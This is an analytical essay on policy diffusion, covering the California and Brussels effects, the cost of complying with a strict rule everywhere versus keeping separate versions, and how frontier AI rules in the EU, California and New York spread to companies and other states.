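Some forms of coercion leave the weaker government no decision to reconsider. A state that preempts local smoking laws keeps its cities' rules as they are for as long as the state law stands. North Carolina's preemption law gave localities three months in which they could still pass rules, and they passed 89, compared with 16 in all the time before. They were trying to secure their rules while they could, and a clause in the state law preserved those rules afterwards.

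### Politics decides which lessons count

The predictions for learners assume that governments read evidence fairly, but Gilardi and Wasserfallen argue that they mostly don't. They consider the classic account, in which successful policies spread because officials evaluate results elsewhere, too technocratic. Policymakers discount evidence against their ideology and take more cues from their own party than from its opponents. They also learn whether a policy is popular, even from cases that provide no evidence of whether it solves a problem. In the Swiss canton of Ticino, 65.4% of voters approved a ban on burqas, although almost the only people who wore them there were rich tourists. Politicians in other cantons soon proposed the same ban.

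Chang Kil Lee and David Strang studied public-sector cuts in rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s. They found that governments responded to evidence that cutting public employment improved economic performance and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth. When governments weigh evidence this way, a policy in favour can survive considerable evidence against it, while one out of favour may be dropped on slight evidence. A rule associated with one party could therefore last in the states that party governs, whatever its results, and be vulnerable wherever power changes hands.

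The critics seem right that learning is selective, since Volden found that states learned more about welfare policy from others that shared their ideology. But states also dropped failing policies, so they must have responded to some evidence despite their ideology. A failure in a politically similar state should do more to unsettle a shared rule than a failure in a politically opposed one.

Gilardi and Wasserfallen, following Andrew Karch and others, note that diffusion researchers tend to study policies that spread widely, partly because the usual statistical methods need a fair number of adoptions. A rule that three states copied and two soon repealed would rarely be included in such a study, so the literature probably makes copied rules look more durable than they are.

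## Trading up and the California effect

Competition between governments drove the Swiss cantons' bequest taxes down, but it can also make rules stricter. American car emission standards tightened for decades while carmakers competed in every state. In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. When a large market adopts a strict rule, firms change their products to keep selling there, and then have reason to accept or support the same rule elsewhere.

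### How California's car standards spread

Los Angeles had such bad smog that California began limiting exhaust emissions in the 1960s, ahead of the federal government. Congress then had to consider what would happen if every state did the same. According to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), a federal health official, James Quigley, told a Senate subcommittee in 1965 that designing engines to different standards in Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania would drive a carmaker out of his mind.

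In 1967 Congress barred every state except California from setting its own emission standards for new cars. California could set stricter standards if the federal government granted it a waiver. Ten years later Congress let other states adopt California's standards, provided they copied them exactly. A carmaker therefore faces at most two American standards.

More than a dozen states eventually copied California, mostly by adopting its 1990 low-emission-vehicle programme. The National Academies credit that programme with helping to define the federal standards too. Carmakers gained from uniformity, but they didn't always support the strict rule. In the late 1990s they agreed to sell cleaner cars nationwide than federal law required, partly to discourage more north-eastern states from adopting California's rules.

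Car-exporting countries also moved toward strict limits after Congress voted in 1970 to cut exhaust emissions by 90%. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, reports that Japan, a large exporter to the United States, put comparable limits into force in 1978, before the Americans did. Germany and Britain, which also exported many cars, proposed the American standards for Europe. France, which sold few cars in the United States, vetoed the proposal.

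### The Delaware effect

Vogel named the California effect in contrast to the Delaware effect, a race toward looser rules. In the usual account, summarized in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002), companies can incorporate in any state, so states relaxed their chartering rules to attract incorporation fees, and Delaware won.

We should expect trading up with limits on car exhaust, because they apply to every car sold in a jurisdiction and a carmaker can't escape them by moving the factory. Chartering rules are more likely to produce a race to laxity, because they apply only to companies registered in the state, and a company can register elsewhere with some paperwork. Rules on how a factory operates, such as limits on what it discharges into a river, fall in between, because the owner can move but at some expense. Between 1977 and 1994, other states, including California's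 immediate neighbours, hardly followed its overall spending on pollution control.

Races to laxity seem to be rarer than the theory suggests. Vogel and Kagan review studies of American states and of countries, which found that environmental rules had little influence on where firms located, mainly because complying was cheap compared with moving. They also cite Miles Kahler's argument that a completed race would leave no tax havens, since taxes would be equally low in every country. But a government that fears losing investment may decline to tighten a rule even if no firm would have left, and studies of where firms move can't detect that.

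### Bradford's five conditions

In *The Brussels Effect*, the law professor Anu Bradford (2012) applied the same reasoning to the European Union, arguing that it can spread its rules without help from international institutions or other governments. In *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, a review of the book that followed, Patrin (2021) recognized the process from an earlier job that involved regular trips to Japan to brief manufacturers on new EU legislation.

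Bradford's account has five conditions:

- Market size. The market must be valuable enough that firms would rather comply than leave.
- Regulatory capacity. The government must have the staff, expertise and powers to write rules and enforce them.
- Strict rules. The rule must be at least as demanding as those elsewhere, or complying with it won't satisfy the others.
- Targets that cannot move away. A bank can book a trade in another country, but a supermarket can't take its shoppers with it.
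- Non-divisibility. It must be impractical or too expensive for a firm to keep separate versions for separate markets.

*Even Giants Need a Club* (Bach and Newman, 2005) explains why the second condition is necessary. The United States and the EU both have huge markets, yet the EU was much more successful at getting third countries to adopt its model for protecting personal data. Bach and Newman attribute the EU's success to institutions that could formulate, monitor and enforce the rules.

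The first four conditions ensure only that firms comply inside the strict market. Carmakers obey British traffic rules by building right-hand-drive cars for Britain, but they still build left-hand-drive cars for France. The fifth condition determines whether a rule also affects what firms do elsewhere.

### One version or two

A firm that must meet a strict rule in one market can sell the strict version everywhere or keep a cheaper version for the other markets. Let c be the extra cost of the strict version per unit, q the number of units sold outside the strict market, and F the cost of keeping two versions. Selling one strict version everywhere is cheaper when

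c × q < F.

Suppose cleaner exhaust equipment adds $200 to a car and the company sells 300,000 cars a year outside California. Fitting it to all of them costs 200 × 300,000 = $60 million. If separate designs, tests, parts and production runs would cost $80 million a year, the company is better off building every car to California's standard. Other figures give different answers:

| Extra cost per car | Cars sold elsewhere | Strict version everywhere | Two versions | Cheaper choice |
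|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 300,000 | $60 million | $80 million | One version |
| $200 | 500,000 | $100 million | $80 million | Two versions |
| $400 | 300,000 | $120 million | $80 million | Two versions |
| $200 | 350,000 | $70 million | $80 million | One version |

If the strict version costs $200 more per car, building only that version is cheaper than keeping two once a company sells fewer than 400,000 cars in states with the lax rule. A company that sells 500,000 cars in those states keeps two versions at first. If New York then copies California and accounts for 150,000 of those sales, only 350,000 remain under the lax rule, and a single strict version becomes cheaper. Each state that copies the rule gives firms more reason to follow it everywhere, which is a form of increasing returns.

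Repeal can reverse this process. Suppose the company with 300,000 sales elsewhere sells another 100,000 cars in California, and California repeals its standard. Removing the equipment from all 400,000 cars would save the company $80 million a year, minus the one-off cost of changing the production line. The company meets the standard elsewhere only because California requires it, so that practice doesn't protect the rule from repeal.

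Some parts of a product can be more divisible than others. Perkins and Neumayer (2010) note in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* that carmakers share basic engine designs across countries but fit different catalytic converters to suit local rules, because the more efficient converters are much more expensive. F is high for the engine, which is costly to redesign for each market, but low for the converter, which is a separate component, so countries with lax rules get the cheaper one.

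### Why a firm would support the strict rule elsewhere

When firms follow one market's strict rule everywhere, companies behave alike across markets, which is called de facto convergence. De jure convergence requires governments to enact the same rule. Vogel and Kagan argue that an exporter would want its home government to copy the strict rule because it could then make larger runs of one product and because the rule would burden domestic rivals that had not prepared for it. They call the resulting alliances of environmentalists and prepared firms "Baptists and bootleggers," after the preachers and illegal sellers who both wanted legal alcohol sales banned.

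The first reason, economies of scale, is weaker than it seems. A company that already sells one strict version everywhere has long production runs without a new law, so it gains only from the second reason, that rivals must now spend $200 more per car. If the law spread everywhere, the company with 500,000 sales elsewhere would spend $100 million on equipment and save $80 million by dropping its second version. It would lose $20 million unless it could raise its prices by at least $40 a car, which is easier when every rival faces the same expense. Economies of scale therefore give a firm a reason to support the law only if the savings cover the cost of the equipment or customers will pay the rest.

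Perkins and Neumayer identify another reason, which applies to cars in poorer countries. Clean engines need clean fuel, and refineries mostly upgrade only when a government makes them, so the law gets exporters the fuel they couldn't secure on their own.

In cosmetics, the first step happened without the second. Bach and Newman (2008), in *Governing Lipitor and Listerine*, report that many American firms adopted the EU's ingredient rules throughout their global operations because separate formulas cost more. When some kept EU-banned ingredients in products for Americans, consumer groups pressed them until they changed. California, Japan, China and the ASEAN countries of south-east Asia all borrowed from the European rules, but the US federal government left the industry largely to regulate itself. Perhaps consumers and firms saw less need for a federal law once the products had changed, in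 which case complying everywhere can make the second step less likely.

Governments can also take the second step without their firms asking for it. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank critical of European technology rules, cites a study finding that countries copied EU data privacy standards to keep their access to the European market and to win political favour. This is closer to coercion or competition between governments than to lobbying by exporters. How long a rule adopted for market access lasts should therefore depend on whether the EU keeps demanding it, whatever domestic firms think.

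### What the statistical tests found

The cleanest test of the first step concerns ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for how firms manage their environmental effects. *Racing to the Bottom?* (Prakash and Potoski 2006) followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged firms to adopt the standard if their country's main export markets had adopted it. Where a country exported mattered more than how much it traded. However, *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?* (Liston-Heyes and Heyes) pooled the published research on exporters and found substantial publication bias. Journals print positive results more readily than null ones, so the published effects are probably too large. ISO 14001 also can't show whether exporters change the law, because firms can get certified without any new legislation.

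Perkins and Neumayer tested for the California effect using car emission standards in up to 147 developing countries. They graded each country's standard from 0 (none or weak) to 4 (equivalent to the EU's Euro 4) and measured how many cars and parts the country exported to places with strict standards. A one-standard-deviation increase in these exports raised the odds of a standard one grade stricter by 90.2%, which would turn a 50% probability into about 66%. The same increase in foreign investment in the car industry raised the odds by 44.7%.

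The export result is more robust than the investment result. It held when each country was compared only with itself over 1993 to 2008, which removes any fixed differences between countries such as Mexico and Kenya. The investment result did not hold, but the investment data had so many gaps that this is weak evidence against it.

Saikawa found that, among 129 countries from 1980 to 2000, those that sent a larger share of their car exports to countries with standards were more likely to adopt their first comprehensive standard (coefficient 1.790, standard error 0.711). If that share rose from none to all, the odds of adopting in a given year would rise about sixfold, from roughly 1% to 6%, though the true multiple could plausibly be between 1.5 and 24. Countries with a weak position in foreign car markets were also more likely to adopt, which Saikawa interprets as pressure from rival exporters.

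Neither study measured lobbying across its whole sample. Perkins and Neumayer acknowledge that a government might copy its trading partners, treat strict standards as industrial policy, or respond to campaigners who point out that local factories already build clean cars. Any of these would produce the same correlation. For China, Saikawa interviewed 41 people, including 18 managers in the car industry, and found that firms with the technology had lobbied for the European standards, which China adopted in 2000, while many domestic firms had opposed them. This is direct evidence for the second step, but it comes from one country, whose government also wanted cleaner air and a stronger car industry.

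### Whether the strict rule stays

Saikawa reports that no country had ever rescinded its car emission standards, which 67 countries had adopted by 2009. Several things could explain this. The standards cleaned the air, the equipment became routine, and the largest markets kept tightening their own rules, so exporters never had the chance to go back to looser standards.

Saikawa's trade figures also suggest that pressure from exporters may weaken as standards spread. Exports roughly doubled when both countries had standards, compared with only the exporter having them (she puts the gain at 120%, though the published coefficients imply about 98%). But high-income countries' car exports fell as more countries adopted standards, which she attributes to stiffer competition between exporters that all met them. With a network effect, the gains would have grown with each new adopter. If exporters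 back a strict rule mainly for the advantage over rivals, they have less reason to defend it once every rival meets it.

The California effect faces a harder test when the large market's own rule is in danger, as California's has been twice. In July 2019, as the Trump administration prepared to loosen federal limits on cars' greenhouse gas emissions, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California's air regulator to keep cutting the emissions of their new cars nationwide by about 3.7% a year. That September the administration revoked the part of California's waiver that covered greenhouse gases and sales of electric cars. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that opposes such regulation, argues against the waiver in its *Supplemental Testimony*. It says California gets special treatment because its geography, weather and traffic make its smog unusually bad, whereas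 greenhouse gases have global effects.

General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration in court. Both groups of carmakers wanted a single national standard but disagreed about which one, as in the battle of the sexes game. General Motors withdrew from the case in November 2020, weeks after Joe Biden won the presidency, and the other two followed early in 2021. A cleaner car cost as much to build as it had before the election, but the companies now expected a different rule to win, and perhaps wanted to be on good terms with the next government. In 2022 the Environmental Protection Agency restored the waiver.

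The second attack was on a different kind of rule, a California requirement that 35% of each carmaker's new cars be zero-emission vehicles in the 2026 model year and 100% by 2035, with some plug-in hybrids counting. Eleven other states had adopted the requirement, and the agency approved a waiver for it in December 2024. In June 2025 President Trump signed a resolution cancelling that waiver and two more cancelling waivers for trucks. Congress had passed all three under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority overturn recent agency rules and stops the agency from issuing substantially the same rule again without new legislation. California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress couldn't use the Act against a waiver because a waiver is not a rule.

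The lawsuit depends on the powers of Congress, so the companies' conduct is better evidence of whether trading up protects a rule. The main carmakers' association, which includes all four signatories of the 2019 deal, had urged Congress to act. General Motors asked its office staff to lobby senators for repeal.

The inequality helps to explain why, since an electric car cost thousands of dollars more to build than a petrol one. At an extra $5,000 a car, converting 300,000 cars elsewhere would cost $1.5 billion, far more than any plausible saving from having one version. A company could also meet a sales quota by selling more electric cars in California while still selling petrol cars in Texas. The quota therefore gave carmakers no reason to want it everywhere. Neither revocation affected California's older limits on smog-forming pollution from cars, which carmakers had long designed their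 cars to meet.

Some states that had copied California began to leave before Congress acted. Virginia dropped the California rules at the end of 2024, Maryland's governor delayed penalties in April 2025, and Vermont's paused enforcement in May. They didn't wait for one another, which suggests that the difficulty of having a different rule from California wasn't holding them in place. The 1977 law that helped California's rule spread also made it easy to abandon, because a state that leaves falls back on the federal standard, which most states already use, and carmakers don't have to build a third version.

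Truckmakers had gone further than the carmakers by promising in 2023 to meet California's truck standards even if the state lost its authority to enforce them. Four of them sued in August 2025, two months after the revocation, to be released from that promise.

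## Whether AI developers will follow the strictest frontier rule everywhere

Like carmakers, AI developers that sell one model in many places must choose between following the strictest rule everywhere and keeping separate versions. Carmakers had one strict standard to consider, California's, but no jurisdiction's frontier AI rules are the strictest on every duty. For example, the EU has the lowest compute threshold, while only Illinois requires an outside audit. Even the deadlines for reporting incidents are hard to rank. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death, but New York allows 72 hours for any incident its law covers. A developer that wanted a single compliance programme would have to combine the strictest parts of several rules.

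Bradford's five conditions help predict whether developers will follow the strictest frontier rule everywhere: a large market, a capable regulator, a strict rule, targets that can't move away, and a product that is expensive to split into regional versions. The first four hold reasonably well for frontier AI, but the fifth holds only for some duties.

### Market, regulator and reach

The EU has 450 million consumers (Christoph, 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*), and few developers would give them up to avoid a testing duty. But some have kept products out of Europe for a time. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 language models and versions that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld at least 11% of them in the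 EU and 7% in the UK, according to Euronews (2026). The web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived in the EU 71 days late. Meta had the highest overall rate of delays and non-releases, at 26%.

Regulation was the primary cause in 56 of the 68 cases, but the AI Act was probably not responsible. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports that the researchers traced most regulatory delays to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. The British figure is consistent with this, since the UK kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU but has no AI Act. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the eight years studied, so the study can't show much about their eventual effect.

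The carmakers' inequality leaves out the option to delay. A developer can release its model in the United States while it finishes its European compliance work, losing only the European revenue it would have earned in the meantime. If that revenue is $2 million a day, a 71-day delay costs $142 million. That is a good reason to finish the work early, but not necessarily to change the American version. The market-size condition therefore holds, but companies may comply late.

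The second condition, a capable regulator, is harder to judge. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can demand information, run its own evaluations, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Since August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, whereas California's cap is $1 million per violation.

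Whether the EU will use these powers is less clear. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two doubts. M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, which studies AI safety from a Global South perspective, thinks the AI Office has too few resources and that developers may therefore end up leading the Code's implementation. The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile.

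There is no clear sign yet that the enforcement powers have changed what developers do. GovAI's data stop in May 2026, and Schwab and colleagues wrote in August that experience with implementing the EU's provisions was only beginning to build up. Simply comparing conduct before and after August 2026 could also mislead, because the duties had already applied for a year and companies expecting fines would have prepared early.

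The EU does meet the third condition, strictness, on testing. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, counting the EU as one, and found that none outside the EU imposed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The American state laws, which they did not map, are stricter than the EU's rules about publication. They also require a developer to describe its assessments and follow its own framework, but they give it more freedom over the framework's content.

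The fourth condition, immobile targets, holds for any model on sale. EU duties apply when a company offers a model in Europe, wherever it trained the model, so a developer can't avoid them by moving a data centre. A model that a developer keeps for its own staff is harder for the EU to regulate. Developers could use a new model internally for months before European rules had much effect on it, although the American state laws cover some internal use.

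### Which duties a developer can limit to one market

The fifth condition depends on what a duty makes a company do. According to interface, a European think tank, the EU Code has a transparency tier, which exempts some open-source releases, and a safety tier for models with systemic risk. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) lists the documents the Act requires under the transparency tier: technical documentation, information for developers who build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

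These tiers don't correspond to what a company can split by market. The copyright policy, for example, affects the model as well as the paperwork, because it must respect the wishes of website owners who opt out of data-mining. When a developer leaves their pages out of the training data, its customers in Texas get the same model unless the developer trains a second one.

Two measures against the same risk can differ greatly in how easily a developer can limit them to one market. Training a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons changes the model itself, but a separate filter that checks answers before the user sees them can be turned on for European accounts alone.

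Other duties concern work that a developer does before release. Once it has tested a model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy the EU, it has the result for every market, so skipping the test elsewhere saves nothing. Security is similar because a thief who steals the model's weights in one country can use them in another. A developer's response to a bad test result can still vary by market. It might withhold the model from Europe but sell it in the United States, where state laws would require the developer to follow its own framework.

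Private documents are the easiest thing for a developer to vary from country to country. A signatory of the EU Code could send other governments a shorter framework than the one it gives the AI Office, or none at all. But once a developer posts its framework online to comply with California's SB 53, people in every country can read it.

The carmakers' inequality gives different answers for these duties. The figures below are invented for a developer that sells in the EU and the United States:

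| What the strict rule requires | Cost of doing it in the other market too | Cost of keeping two versions | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave some data out of training | $100 million in lost sales | $300 million for a second training run | One version |
| Filter the model's answers | $100 million in lost sales | $5 million | Two versions |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Nothing | $1 million for separate procedures | One version |
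| Give regulators fuller private documents | $2 million | $0.5 million | Two versions |

If the missing data made the model so much worse that the company lost $400 million in sales, it would be worth training a second model for the laxer market. So expensive training makes a strict rule more likely to affect other markets, but a burdensome enough rule can still lead a company to offer different models in different markets.

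AI companies already vary their privacy policies by country. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 providers in five countries. Many of the edits were in sections written for particular countries or audiences, and OpenAI had a separate policy for Europe. Companies changed their policies mainly because of new products and regulators' actions. The study covers only privacy documents, but companies could presumably write separate safety reports for Europe too.

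Two published safety frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, set thresholds by what a model can do, with no separate thresholds for users in different countries. In December 2025 Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's new law, and it covers the same models that Anthropic sells outside the state.

### Christoph and Iradukunda on the EU Code

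Joel Christoph and Iradukunda disagree about how far European duties will spread in this way. Schwab and colleagues summarize both arguments.

Christoph argued in April 2026 that AI compliance is divisible in a way that data protection was not. To comply with the GDPR, firms rebuilt the systems that collect, process and store personal data, so running a weaker system elsewhere made no economic sense. With AI, the trained model can stay the same in every market while the risk assessments and disclosures around it change. A developer can give European customers full documentation and offer others the minimum. A second set of documents costs little compared with building the model.

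Iradukunda argued in October 2025 that the Code's safety measures all operate on the model itself, not on the products built on it. Since customising a model for each market is expensive, signatories would apply the measures everywhere, and the Code would become a global baseline for them.

Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. He accepts that the EU's mitigation requirements may eventually force changes to the model itself, and that the EU could then shape practice elsewhere if it specifies those requirements early enough. The two therefore disagree mainly about whether the Code already requires such changes.

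Iradukunda seems right about testing and security, though not quite because customising models is costly. A company could skip a test without changing its model, but it runs the test once because one result serves every market. But "throughout" goes too far, because filters and access limits can protect against a model's risks without altering it, and a report to the AI Office needn't go anywhere else. Christoph's argument is convincing for those duties and for most of the Act's transparency tier.

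His comparison with the GDPR also needs care. Companies split their privacy documents by region too, as OpenAI's European privacy policy shows. They found it hard to split the underlying data systems, just as AI developers find it hard to split a trained model. The two laws differ in how much of each applies to the underlying systems or models rather than to the documents.

It is also unclear how much the Code adds, since the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. If OpenAI would have run a biological weapons test anyway, the Code is not the reason Americans get a tested model. The Code raises the global baseline only where it makes a company do more than it otherwise would. CSET is more cautious about the safety chapter than Iradukunda. It says the chapter, as a minimum standard of practice, may indicate the norms that shape expectations worldwide.

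Christoph's February article, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, describes how even safety documents might spread beyond the EU. A compliance team preparing its first EU safety report can write it for Europe alone or make it reusable for other regulators. Suppose a report for a single regulator costs $1 million, while a reusable one costs $2 million plus $0.2 million to adapt it for each regulator. For two regulators, separate reports cost $2 million and the reusable one $2.4 million, so the team writes separate reports. For five, the reusable one costs $3 million instead of $5 million. The EU's format would then spread because it saves money, even if no other government had adopted the EU's rules.

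Christoph thinks the EU can help achieve that saving by standardizing how developers report their tests. A summary would state which model version the evaluators tested, how much access they had, how they drew out the model's abilities, and what statistical tests they used. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether the evaluation met its own threshold without repeating it. The practical obstacles are that qualified evaluators are scarce, methods change faster than formal standards, and the criteria for a serious incident were still partly unspecified when he wrote. He also concedes that countries with their own AI industries may prefer a domestic system even if it costs more.

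Delays in official guidance make companies less likely to reuse one compliance system across jurisdictions. In his April article, Christoph argued that while guidance stays vague, companies build interim compliance packages on their own reading of the rules. These become systems for one jurisdiction that are expensive to unify later. Set-up costs would then keep the rules different across jurisdictions, as they did with Spain's railway gauge.

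### Who signed the Code and who refused

According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Code by early August 2025 and Google had committed to signing. Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed too. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act.

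Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and objected to the copyright requirements as overreach. Cost doesn't seem to explain this choice, since testing a frontier model costs far more than writing documents. xAI had already promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, so it had largely agreed to do the work the safety chapter required. The copyright chapter would have limited the training data for a model it sells everywhere, and companies may object most to duties they can't confine to Europe.

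Meta refused to sign the Code but must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and xAI must do the same for the two chapters it didn't sign. A signature concerns a company's European obligations, so it doesn't prove that the company applies the Code outside Europe. The signatures do show that most leading American developers preferred a known route to compliance over arguing with the AI Office about alternatives.

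Meta's position is unusual because it gave away the weights of its Llama models. EU users brought it no direct revenue from the models, so it had less reason to follow EU rules to keep access to that large market. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. It later wrote the exclusion into the licence. A licence clause makes it very easy to treat one market differently, although it can't stop anyone in Europe from downloading the weights.

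### The forecasts and the doubts about exporting the Act

Two forecasts from 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, reached different conclusions about its influence abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that parts of the EU's regime were likely to change both companies' products and other governments' laws. They thought the effect on companies was most likely for large American firms with "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or assessing credit. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* expected a worldwide impact but only a limited Brussels effect.

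The question is still open. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, so the companies Siegmann and Anderljung had in mind haven't yet had to comply. The rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers developed after the original proposal, took effect first. Developers' acceptance of the Code's safety chapter is some evidence of an effect on firms, but it concerns systems that weren't central to the forecast. The prediction about other governments looks weaker so far, since few have copied the Act, as CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* points out.

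*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation*, an article in the Network Law Review, also expects limited influence, though it accepts that some of the Act's main features could spread abroad in the ways earlier EU digital laws did. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that experimentalist governance describes the Act's influence outside Europe better than the Brussels effect does. Under experimentalist governance, authorities pursue broad common goals in their own ways, compare results, and revise their rules. The EU and other countries would then learn from one another, rather than other countries simply adopting the EU's finished rule.

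Much about the Code fits Crum's description. Reviews were planned for every two years, testing methods are unsettled, and safety institutes from several countries are comparing them. But the EU can learn from other regulators and still affect what companies do abroad. If a developer adds a test because of the Code and then sells the tested model everywhere, customers outside the EU benefit from the test whatever their governments decide. Crum's account is more useful for predicting laws than for predicting how companies treat a model.

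Marco Almada and Anca Radu think the Brussels effect is likely and worry about its consequences. They argue that spreading the EU's AI Act as a template could undermine many of the European values it is meant to promote. The Act borrows heavily from product safety law, and a country could copy its checklists without having the courts and rights that accompany them in Europe.

This concern is serious for a system that screens job applicants, because a product safety check may miss unfairness to the applicants the system rejects. It applies less to a test of whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, which resembles an ordinary safety test and protects people under any legal system. If the sceptics are right that few governments will copy the Act, the harm Almada and Radu fear would also be smaller. Chatham House still sees value in the Code because other governments, many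 of which are moving away from hard regulation of AI, can learn from how it works without adopting it.

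## How frontier AI rules have spread between jurisdictions

A rule can reach other countries through companies without any government copying it, but in the United States, state governments have copied one another. Three states have nearly the same frontier AI law, and their drafts, committee analyses and signing statements show fairly well who borrowed what. Why they borrowed it is harder to establish, because learning, emulation, competition and coercion can all produce the same text.

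### A vetoed bill, an expert group and SB 53

The state laws all draw on a bill that never took effect, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a large model, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reproduces, he accepted that California might have to act without Congress. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used, and he wanted rules based on evidence.

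Newsom then commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its June 2025 report supported public disclosure of risks and safeguards, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. It argued that policymakers and outside experts should be able to see AI developers' risk assessments, citing other industries such as tobacco, where companies had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the report's recommendations into law, and the statute's findings credit the group.

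The central duty, to write and follow a safety framework, came from companies' voluntary practice. Anthropic told the legislature that SB 53 would "formalize practices" it and other developers already followed. It also warned in its letter that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programmes. Anthropic therefore had the same reason to support the bill as a carmaker that had already fitted cleaner engines and wanted its rivals to do the same.

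California's legislators learned more from experts and companies than from other governments. The committee's analysis names the EU AI Act as an inspiration, alongside SB 1047 and the working group's report, but the statute shows little sign of the Act's influence. California kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although the working group had described the EU's lower threshold and the other criteria the EU's regulator can consider, such as the number of users. According to Schwab and colleagues, a 2026 comparison by Gomez and others found that SB 53's main categories of harm, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in the EU regime. The EU's Code of Practice requires a framework similar to SB 53's, but both sets of drafters could have taken the idea from the companies. Europe probably supplied the principle that the most capable models need their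 own rules, rather than text for California to copy.

The threshold comes from a different source, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which applied to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". SB 53 and New York's law use the same words. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the phrase now has legal force in both states.

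The legislature also ignored some of the group's advice. The report cautioned against thresholds based on company size because a small company can build a powerful model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. SB 53 nevertheless reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted this advice in arguing against the bill. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. New York and Illinois later copied the revenue threshold, so one of the template's most widely shared features goes against the expert group's advice.

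Opposition inside California shaped the state's bill more visibly than any other government did. To meet objections, the sponsors raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Other states later copied this compromise version.

### New York's rewritten RAISE Act

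New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) described the California measure as mirroring New York's, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* traces both to SB 1047. The two bills initially differed in substantial ways. New York's kept SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, so it could have applied to a different group of companies than California's did.

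New York began copying California's law once the RAISE Act reached Governor Hochul. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she reportedly threatened to replace the bill's whole text with California's or else veto it. She then agreed on a compromise with the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, and signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it in the new year. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

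Much of the replacement text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, is California's. SB 53 opens by declaring that "California is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", and New York's version makes the same claim for New York. Four other passages show how closely the drafters worked from the California text and where they departed from it:

| Passage | California SB 53 | New York, as rewritten |
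|---|---|---|
| Benefits of AI | "medicine, wildfire forecasting and prevention, and climate science" | "medicine, wildfire forecasting and prevention, and climate modeling" |
| Start of the deadline for incident reports | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that it happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
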